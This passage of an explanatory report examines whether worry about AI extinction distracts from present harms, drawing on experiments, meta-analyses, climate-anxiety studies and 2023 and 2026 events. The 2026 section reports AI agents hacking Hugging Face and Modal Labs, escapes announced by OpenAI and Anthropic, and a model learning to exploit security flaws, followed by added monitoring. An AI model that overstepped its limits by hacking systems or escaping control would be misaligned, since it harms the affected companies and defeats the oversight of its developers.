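
The result also fits poorly with another of Field's conclusions. Experts who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, one might expect Russell's explanation to have changed people's views at least a little. But five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether education reduces scepticism. The causation could also run the other way, if people who consider the risk far-fetched never bother to learn the vocabulary.

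None of the nine statements concerned discrimination, surveillance or other current harms, so Field's experiment can't show whether warnings displaced concern about them. It does suggest that a single alarming article is unlikely to redirect an established researcher.

### Stories that widened people's view

Imagining what could go wrong might also make people notice more kinds of harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* with 45 people, mostly students and professionals in computing fields. Each participant considered a healthcare product, such as software that infers stress from a video of someone's face or a system that listens constantly to older people with dementia. They had to describe at least two possible benefits and two possible harms.

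One group went straight to the task after a tutorial. A second group first read two short stories about the product, one where it helped and one where it did harm. A third group spent about 15 minutes in an online discussion built around such stories, with AI programs playing a moderator and experts such as a doctor or nurse.

Two annotators sorted the harms people named into 17 types. In the group without stories, three types made up 79% of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. Cultural harms, political harms and violence enabled by technology came up only in the discussion group.

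Zhao and colleagues summarised the spread of answers with Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of answers that falls into a given type, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{17} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*H* is zero when every answer belongs to one type and about 4.09 when the answers are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

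| Group | Entropy of harms | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Read stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Discussed stories | 3.70 | 13.0 |

All the differences between groups were statistically significant (p < 0.001). One participant said "the story shifted my focus to the negative aspect of things", but the benefits that people named also became more varied. Their entropy rose from 2.41 without stories to 3.24 with them and 3.87 with discussion.

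These differences are large, but each group had only about 15 people, and the annotators agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms. Participants may also have repeated harms they heard in the discussion without getting better at foreseeing them. For example, someone could write down a cultural misunderstanding that a simulated nurse had just raised.

As the answers spread over more types of harm, the share about the most common types had to fall, which the entropy score doesn't show. On a strict reading of the distraction claim, the stories distracted people from privacy. Few people would call this distraction, because thinking about more kinds of harm seems like an improvement when the task is to anticipate what could go wrong. It would be less welcome in a hospital that could fix only one problem.

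The stories were about everyday failures, such as a program misjudging a construction worker's health because he didn't take many steps. None were about human extinction, so a story about rogue superintelligence might not have the same effect. Still, the experiment counts against the general idea that speculation narrows people's view.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" in 1997 to explain why concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. The COVID-19 pandemic was a strong test of this idea because it was sudden, frightening and not caused by climate policy.

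Weber took part in one of the largest studies of the pandemic's effect, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023). An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), lists about 15,000 survey responses collected between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The survey covered Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York.

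As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

The poster went further, with the claim that "worry begets worry" and that concern about both climate change and terrorism rose alongside the pandemic. The regression tables that accompany the preprint, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, support this less well. When daily COVID-19 cases rose, worry about climate change rose by a tiny amount, and worry about terrorism did not detectably change. In the American sample, people who worried more about COVID-19 also worried a good deal more about climate change, but some people worry more about everything, which would produce the same pattern. The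 poster partly addresses this by reporting that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too.

The fall in attention was much easier to see. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted the links that Americans shared on Facebook. On a typical day between August 2019 and late March 2020, 0.25% of those links were about climate change. From then until early August the figure was 0.05%, a drop of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so the drop wasn't just due to people sharing more links about the virus. Sharing recovered in the autumn, during record wildfires, and then dropped again.

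Evensen and colleagues found the same split between attention and concern in Britain. Three months into lockdown, 55% of the people they surveyed called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19. Having heard about events such as the Australian wildfires or the school climate strikes didn't predict any change in how serious people thought climate change was. Their concern seems to have been hard to raise or lower.

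So worry and attention followed different patterns, though there are exceptions. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review about young people, cites studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or armed conflict, and calls the overall evidence mixed.

Spisak and colleagues raise the possibility that people tell surveys they care about climate change because it is the respectable answer, even when they have stopped engaging with it. If so, some of the apparent stability of worry comes from how researchers measure it. The same objection applies to Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants may have felt they ought to take bias seriously whatever they had just read.

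The ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected resemble measures of worry more than measures of attention. The pandemic studies suggest that the distraction claim is less likely to hold for worry than for attention. If AI is like climate change in this respect, people could remain just as concerned about biased algorithms while reading and talking about them much less.

COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and terrorism on Twitter and in the news, but coverage of the economy rose with coverage of the virus. Psychologists use the term affect generalization for the rival hypothesis that worry spreads between related threats. Because some worries may compete while others reinforce each other, *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, a study of 31 European countries, looks for both patterns at once with equations that ecologists use for interacting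 species.

Extinction and biased algorithms are both AI topics, so people who start reading about one might go on to read about the other. The comparison with the economy is imperfect, because the pandemic put people out of work and so gave journalists a separate reason to cover unemployment, but talk of extinction doesn't create new cases of discrimination. Researchers could test whether readers move between the two AI topics by repeating the headline experiment and then letting people choose what to read next.

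## Psychological studies: does anxiety help or hinder action?

The wasted-effort version of the distraction claim implies that anxious people would do more to reduce the danger from AI if they were calm. Psychologists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly in people worried about their health, the climate or problems in their own lives. Their experiments suggest that worrying makes people slightly worse at solving problems. But frightening messages make people somewhat more likely to act, especially if they also learn that the action works.

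### How worry differs from problem-solving

In Towson University's *Understanding why we worry may help us stop doing it*, the psychologist Sandra Llera describes worry as repeated thoughts and mental images about a threat whose outcome is uncertain and may be bad. Problem-solving can start from the same threat, but it involves thinking of possible solutions, choosing one and trying it. An engineer who lies awake imagining that an AI model will deceive its developers is worrying, and she moves to problem-solving when she works out which test would catch the deception.

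Llera says people often mistake worry for problem-solving, since both involve concentrating on a distressing issue and looking for a way to avoid the worst. *The Dual Effects of Critical Thinking Disposition on Worry* describes a theory that worry does begin as a real attempt to solve a problem, but then becomes rigid. One of the strongest predictors of worry is the belief that one has a duty to keep thinking, which researchers measure with statements such as "It is irresponsible to stop thinking". People who believe AI threatens humanity's survival might well agree with such statements.

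Worry also tends to be vague. In *The influence of abstract/concrete thinking on social problem solving*, Drost, Watkins and Spinhoven start from the theory that worriers think in abstract words and that this interferes with finding solutions. The thought that nobody has tested a particular model for deception suggests a next step, unlike the thought that AI will end badly.

Some people prefer to worry because it protects them from disappointment. Llera gives the example of a student who expects to fail an exam and so feels no sudden drop in mood when she does. *Contrast avoidance predicts and mediates the effect of trait worry* (2023) examined this habit in 185 people, 42 of whom had generalized anxiety disorder. Those who tried harder to avoid emotional swings had more difficulty on most measures of problem-solving. The habit also accounted for part of the link between being a worrier and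 solving problems badly.

### Does worrying lead to worse solutions?

Llera and Newman (2020), in *Worry impairs the problem-solving process*, ran the first experiment that made people worry and then tested how well they solved problems. They recruited 96 people who habitually worried a lot and 89 who worried little, and asked them each to describe a current problem in their lives. They then randomly assigned 60 participants to worry about the problem, 63 to think about it objectively, and 62 to do a breathing exercise.

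Everyone then came up with solutions and picked the one they thought was most effective. They rated their confidence in it and how likely they were to carry it out. Experimenters who didn't know each participant's group also rated the solution.

People who had worried produced less effective solutions than people who had thought objectively, whether or not they were habitual worriers. Llera told Towson University that the difference was slight. Among habitual worriers, worrying also lowered confidence in the solution. Those who had worried were still more anxious than either of the other groups after finding a solution.

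The evidence on intentions is weaker. People who felt more worried said they were less likely to carry out their solution, even after Llera and Newman accounted for how much each person usually worried. But this is a correlation, and someone who has thought of only a poor solution has reason to feel worried and reason not to use it.

It is also unclear how much of the difference in quality came from worry itself. Llera and Newman report the difference between worry and objective thinking, not between worry and the breathing exercise, so objective thinking may have helped more than worry hurt. Either way, an hour of calm analysis would be worth more to an AI safety researcher than an hour of worry. But her work differs from the task in the experiment, because she develops ideas over months and has colleagues who can reject the bad ones, while the participants worked on a personal problem in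 a single session.

A likely reason for the poorer solutions is that worry takes up working memory, the capacity to hold and use information briefly, as it did for habitual worriers in the random-key experiment. *How do worry and clinical status impact working memory performance?* found that more worry made working memory less efficient in a sample of people with and without mental disorders.

### Worry about a particular danger

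Worry might still make people act, even if it makes them think less well. In *When We Should Worry More*, participants watched a video about melanoma, a skin cancer, and then played a game about lost luggage in which they could buy items. The more the video had worried them, the larger the share of their money they spent on sun protection. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

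General worry had no such benefit. People who worried more about life in general had weaker intentions to protect themselves from the sun, and general anxiety was unrelated to what they bought. If AI is similar, a person who worries specifically about AI may do more about it than someone who worries about everything.

Sun protection is an unusually easy case, though, because the participants knew what to buy, could afford it in the game and had good reason to think it worked. Few people who worry about AI are in that position.

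### Fear with and without something to do

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the extended parallel process model, a psychological model of how people respond to warnings. According to the model, a person who hears a warning judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems large, their response depends on whether they believe the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they believe they can do it (self-efficacy).

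Someone who holds both beliefs tries to control the danger, for example by looking for information or getting vaccinated. Someone who feels threatened but lacks those beliefs tries to control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, reject the message or persuade themselves that the threat is small.

Suppose two programmers read the same alarming forecast about AI. One knows of a safety project that she could contribute to and thinks would help, so she writes to the team. The other is convinced nothing can be done, and a week later he has dismissed the forecasters as cranks. If the model is right, he may now feel calmer than she does because he has given up on the problem. Comparing worried people with calm people would then overstate how useful worry is, since some of the calm people would be avoiding the subject.

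Researchers have tested the model with hundreds of fear appeals, which are messages meant to frighten people into acting. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals raised scores for attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29) relative to comparison groups. The average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

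They found that frightening messages worked better when the messages also said that the recommended action was effective or that people could do it. Messages without such statements had a weaker effect but didn't backfire on average. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, had also found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when people heard that they could do something effective. They also found more evidence that fear appeals prompted defensive avoidance.

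Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of reassurance separately. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and looked only at intentions and behaviour. The table gives some of their results.

| Frightening messages | Comparisons | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 158 | 0.31 |
| Said that the action works | 81 | 0.35 |
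| Didn't mention whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| Cast doubt on whether it works | 17 | 0.23 |
| About cancer | 16 | 0.55 |
| About vaccines, other diseases or weight | 30 | 0.52 |
| About smoking | 29 | 0.27 |
| About driving | 6 | 0.13 |
| About the environment or society | 11 | 0.06 |

Telling people that the action works roughly doubled the effect. Telling them that they could do it made no clear difference (the effect was 0.29 with that information and 0.31 without it). This fits poorly with the model, in which people need both beliefs, but only one of the 84 manuscripts varied the two kinds of information independently, so the effect of self-efficacy is still poorly tested. Under the model, messages that cast doubt on the action should also have driven people towards avoidance, but they didn't.

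Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons in which everyone received a frightening message but only some people received encouraging information about what to do. That information had an effect of 0.79, considerably larger than the effect of fear alone. However, some comparison groups received discouraging information instead of none, which would make the gap larger.

Results vary a great deal between experiments. In one by Wong and Cappella that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, fear had no effect on intentions when the efficacy message was weak (−0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. An experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux found almost the opposite. Fear had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and −0.11 when people were told only that they were able to exercise, with just 40 people in each comparison.

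### How far fear appeals tell us about AI

These averages probably overstate how much a warning about AI would prompt people to act. Four fifths of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons were about health, where a person can often protect themselves with one decision, such as getting vaccinated. Nobody can protect themselves from an AI catastrophe that way. Environmental threats are more similar to AI risk, and fear had almost no effect there, though that result comes from only 11 comparisons.

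Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they must keep doing, such as exercising. A frightening article might therefore persuade someone to sign an open letter more easily than to spend ten years on AI safety.

Much of the research measures what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding fear to the message made no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which Bigsby and Albarracín cite, found no significant average effect on behaviour across eight comparisons. Albarracín worked on both of the larger meta-analyses, and they share many experiments, so their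 agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Only 71 of the 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* included a direct measure of fear. The rest can show that alarming messages persuade people, but some of those people may have been persuaded by the information without feeling afraid.

Still, response efficacy seems relevant to how people talk about AI. A campaign for tetanus vaccination can truthfully say that the vaccine works, but nobody can say that about a method for controlling a system much more capable than people. An honest warning about AI therefore has to promise less, for example that testing a model can reveal dangerous behaviour before release. Self-efficacy raises a different problem, because there are too few openings for people who want to help, and making applicants more confident doesn't add any.

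### Climate anxiety and environmental action

Like AI risk, climate change is a danger that no individual can remove, and researchers have studied anxiety about it extensively. The largest meta-analysis, by Clara Kühner and colleagues, covers 94 studies of about 170,000 adults in 27 countries. In these studies, people with more climate anxiety had poorer well-being, but they also saved more energy at home, took part in more activism and supported climate policy more (Dunne, 2025, *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*). General anxiety didn't account for these links.

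*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combines 60 results from 20 studies and finds an average correlation of 0.24 between eco-anxiety and pro-environmental action. If both follow a bell curve, about 58% of the more anxious half of the population would also be in the more active half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.36 for collective action, such as activism and advocacy, and 0.22 for private behaviour, such as recycling.

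Results varied widely around that average. The true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups anxious people probably do less. There was some evidence that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this barely changed the average. The reported total of 34,206 participants probably counts many people more than once, since the largest sample had 2,080 people and the median was 476.

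The correlations don't show whether anxiety causes action, because about 88% of the results came from studies that measured anxiety and action at a single point in time. Kühner's team found more climate anxiety among people who regularly encounter information about the climate, a group that includes climate scientists. Some of these scientists may have become anxious because of their work, and the same may happen to people who join AI safety teams.

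Another possibility is that people act because they consider the problem serious, and feel anxious for the same reason. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* tried to separate concern from anxiety in surveys of people in Britain. Both were linked to more action, and anxiety seemed to explain part of the link between concern and action, but concern was linked to action even without anxiety. This fits the idea that a person can work on a danger they take seriously without being distressed about it.

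Another problem is that a questionnaire may count motivation to act as part of anxiety, in which case people with higher scores would be expected to act more. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* found that the "behavioral engagement" part of a climate anxiety scale predicted behaviour, while the parts about distress and difficulty functioning were linked to it weakly or not at all, depending on the statistical model.

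Severe anxiety may affect action differently from moderate anxiety. *When climate anxiety motivates versus paralyzes* surveyed 1,205 Dutch people and found that environmental behaviour rose with anxiety up to a point and then fell. A curve fitted the answers better than a straight line. Some psychologists call this decline eco-paralysis, meaning that people feel too overwhelmed to act. The survey can't show that anxiety caused the decline, and people who are unwell for other reasons may do less of everything.

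The climate surveys and the fear experiments appear to conflict. In the surveys, anxious people do more for the environment, but in the experiments, frightening messages about the environment or society hardly change what people do or intend to do. One explanation is that a few minutes of fear may not affect people the way months of anxiety do. Another is that much of the correlation comes from committed people becoming anxious. The second explanation deserves some weight because the experiments are better evidence of cause.

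Even if anxiety increases climate action, the effect might not carry over to AI research. People can recycle just as well when they are frightened, but safety researchers have to solve hard problems, and Llera and Newman found that worry makes it harder to find good solutions. Anxiety could both bring people into the field and lower the quality of their work, which is the trade-off in the earlier break-even illustration.

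### Distress among people who fear AI

None of these experiments or meta-analyses tested people who fear AI, and surveys such as Quinnipiac's measure how concerned people are, but not whether the concern disrupts their sleep or work. First-hand accounts address that question more directly. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses it in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He writes a newsletter about AI and thinks it very likely that advanced AI would destroy everything of value unless people solve some extremely hard problems.

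Mowshowitz thinks worried people rarely react in proportion to what they believe. Many shut the subject out and live as though the risk didn't exist, which is close to fear control in the fear model. He is more tolerant of this than the model would imply, because it at least spares people despair and financial ruin. Others overreact. He recalls an earlier episode in which people made drastic choices based on beliefs that, in his view, they had mostly absorbed from one another. He says he saw some of this himself and cites another person's report of dozens of cases.

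His main advice is that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and fairly near. He tells readers to keep saving, to have children if they want them, and not to run up debts they assume they will never have to repay. A normal future might still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will find that stressful too. He also thinks that people who burn out are less useful to the cause, and argues that it is better to stay healthy and solvent in case a real opportunity to help comes later.

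This agrees with Llera's findings, but it is weak evidence. Mowshowitz describes people he knows or has heard about, and he doesn't compare the work of anxious and calm researchers. His stories can't show how common burnout is in AI safety, or whether fear causes it, since long hours and insecure funding can also wear down researchers who aren't frightened.

He also thinks that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities, though he gives no figures for how often this happens. If he is right, fear could push someone to act and still add to the danger. Studies of climate anxiety mostly avoid this problem, because recycling more seldom makes climate change worse. His claim is a reason to ask what worried people end up working on, as well as how many of them act.

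## What followed the rises in public concern in 2023 and 2026

Millions of people have started talking about AI catastrophe at once twice, in the spring of 2023 and the late summer of 2026. Experiments on individuals can't show the effects of such an event, but there is some record of how laws changed and where money and people went after each one. We can't compare that record with a world in which AI advanced just as fast and nobody talked about extinction, so whatever followed the worry might have happened anyway. The two episodes can still count against the stronger predictions, such as a collapse in funding for work on present harms.

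### 2023: five places to look for displacement

Concern about extinction rose quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety had published its extinction statement. Critics said this drew attention away from present harms, and others disagreed. Late that year Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction, complained that both sides were confident and neither had looked at any data, and he examined five kinds himself.

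President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main piece of Western AI policy after that spring. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which suggests that concern about extinction had not crowded out attention to present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased algorithms, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill takes little effort.

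At the British government's summit in November 2023, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the evidence from the order. The organisers had said from the start that existing international processes and national laws could deal better with bias and misinformation.

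Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether searches about extinction from AI reduced searches for 14 other topics: four harms or fields, five critics and five organisations. His model allowed for general interest in AI, which would raise all of these searches together. The table gives six of the results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for each topic normally vary. The last column compares the months after extinction became a big story with the preceding months, back to ChatGPT's release.

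| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, a linguist and AI critic | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
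| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 topics. Of the other four effects, two are positive and two are negative. Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but the interval for "AI ethics" is also just below zero. Searches for both topics still rose a lot, so talk of extinction at most slowed their growth.

The estimates assume that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false. A war or an election could reduce searches for both extinction and bias in the same month, and the model would then miss some displacement. "Copyright" is also a poor search term because most people who type it aren't thinking about AI.

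Critics who focus on present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after that spring as before. Three of them, Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had sudden jumps. This is weaker evidence of public interest in present harms than it seems, because journalists who write about extinction need someone to quote on the other side. A critic can become famous for disputing the extinction story while few people read about the harms she studies.

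In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $0.57 million. In August 2023 it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. Foundations take months to decide, so some of these grants may reflect opinions formed before the spring. Even so, the grants make it unlikely that donors abandoned the field.

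People who reject the distraction claim sometimes say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald found this reply weak. He suspected that few environmentalists care only about present damage, and that those few do complain. He thought perhaps more of them should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes from many of the same sources as climate change. Rich countries mostly dealt with air pollution before they turned to climate change, but that could have happened even if climate change did distract people, so the comparison doesn't settle the question for AI.

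Grunewald concluded that attention to extinction had probably not reduced attention or money for present harms up to that point. He also came to think the question wasn't very important. He argued that critics object to the focus on existential risk because they think the risk is imaginary or unknowable, not because it lies in the future, so the real dispute is about how large the risk is.

He is right that priorities should depend on the size of the risk, but the empirical question is still useful. A minister who takes both kinds of harm seriously needs to know whether a new programme on one will reduce the budget for the other.

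### The same strands three years on

The strongest policy example, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day in office. Its provisions on bias and on dangerous models ended together, with neither concern protecting or displacing the other.

Britain's AI Safety Institute has lasted longer. Rishi Sunak's government launched it at the November 2023 summit, building on a taskforce set up that spring with £100 million. The institute tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A government would have been very unlikely to fund that work in 2023 if nobody had been worried, so the institute is the clearest case from that year of worry leading to more AI safety work.

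The institute is also one of the few cases where someone separated the two kinds of harm. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which could fairly be cited for the distraction claim. But in the same announcement the government created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and named fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. These are present harms too, so the institute dropped some and took up others, probably more because of politics than fear of extinction.

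Foundations have continued to fund work on present harms. In October 2025, ten of them, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme.

The public hasn't lost interest in these harms either. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten American adults said they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. These figures fit the headline experiments, in which people who read about extinction mostly didn't lose interest in other harms.

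The old accusation also persists. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an autumn 2026 essay in Prospect magazine, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

### A petition from inside the companies

In 2026 the alarm came largely from people who build AI. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it became the first frontier company to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents these events as the background to the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which Klein later raised with Huang.

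AI company employees published the petition on 28 July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow that development if necessary, but they weren't asking for an immediate halt.

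By early August, 1,324 people had signed the petition, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the petition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

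The signatories outnumber the AI safety field, if the estimate of 1,100 FTE is right. Some of them already do safety work, but Meta's chief scientist presumably doesn't spend most of his week on it. So a lot of people at these companies are worried enough to sign a public warning but still do other jobs, and signing doesn't immediately change what they work on. If governments took up the request, someone would have to invent ways to check that a rival company or country had slowed down. That would be new safety work, created partly because of the petition.

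The AI companies had not slowed down by September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described them as going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. Critics told Axios that these appeals were a tactic to raise valuations and bring in rules that would suit the largest companies. Axios had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and thought they were truly frightened. Both could be true, since some people at a company may be frightened while others use the warnings to its advantage.

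The July breach led more directly to safety work than the petition did. Altman said it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had announced similar escapes about a week apart, paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Both companies were responding to something that had already gone wrong, and a company with no interest in existential risk might have done the same after a hack of that size.

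### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation.

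Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. By 10 September, his post had 41 million views and Coxon's had 159 million, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

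Other people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen in September, mainly because it had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also mentions the "availability cascade", a term Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

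The three resignations had quite different effects on safety work:

- Leike led safety research at OpenAI and went on to do similar work at Anthropic. His departure moved safety work from one company to another.
- Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic and left, distressed about the pace of progress, to study poetry. If he doesn't return, worry removed a safety worker.
- Coxon did research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. That is capabilities work, so his departure took nothing away from safety.

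If Anthropic replaces Coxon with someone equally good, his leaving barely slows it down either, and any real effect has to come from the attention he attracted. Coxon also urged other lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, which Fortune (2026) read as a call to follow him out. Sharma's case better supports the wasted-effort version, since worry seems to have led him, an experienced person, to leave the field. But his case has to be weighed against the people whom worry brings in. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that the company's sense of doom attracts talent more often than it drives it away.

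### How much did public worry rise?

Attention rose in September. The rise in worry is harder to measure, because few pollsters had asked the same question before and after. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Nearly all of the change over those three years was among liberals, and Coxon can have had little to do with most of it.

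Before the resignation, even voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction rarely ranked it among their top issues. Lakshya Jain polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Of those polled, 27% thought extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still ranked two other issues higher. That quarter made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

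People who rank AI risk below the cost of living can't be spending much energy worrying about it. This weakens the version of the distraction claim that says worry wastes effort. It also slightly weakens the opposing view, because a belief held this lightly is unlikely to make many people change careers.

Some politicians reacted in September. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed a ban on developing models that are out of control. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, so at least some of the new attention went to harm AI had already done.

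The movement was already well under way before Coxon's post. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. On 4 September, four days before the post, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote an open letter demanding that the companies agree at once on a framework to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

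Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon's warning left out the most essential thing, what people are supposed to do about it. The research on fear appeals suggests that this omission weakens a warning. Readers of Coxon's post who aren't lab researchers could share it, phone a legislator or just worry.

### The White House accord

In mid-September, President Trump was still resisting calls for a slowdown and attacking Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Six companies joined (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, Center for AI Safety newsletter). The commitments are voluntary, and some concern safety staff.

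The timing suggests that public worry helped to produce the accord, though several other pressures were building too. The summer's breaches had embarrassed the companies. The heads of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #81* that these calls added to the attention after Coxon's post. Midterm elections were five weeks away. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and voluntary commitments gave a president who opposed a slowdown something to offer voters. The Center for AI Safety (2026) judged afterwards that the midterms had favoured candidates who back AI regulation.

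The signing of the accord doesn't by itself show that safety work has increased. A company can meet a promise about safety staff by hiring people, moving them from product teams, or giving a new title to people who already do the job. Hiring adds to the total number of safety staff if the new staff don't come from other safety organisations, and so do transfers from product teams. New titles add nothing, and a press release won't show which method a company used.

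### Should safety-minded staff leave?

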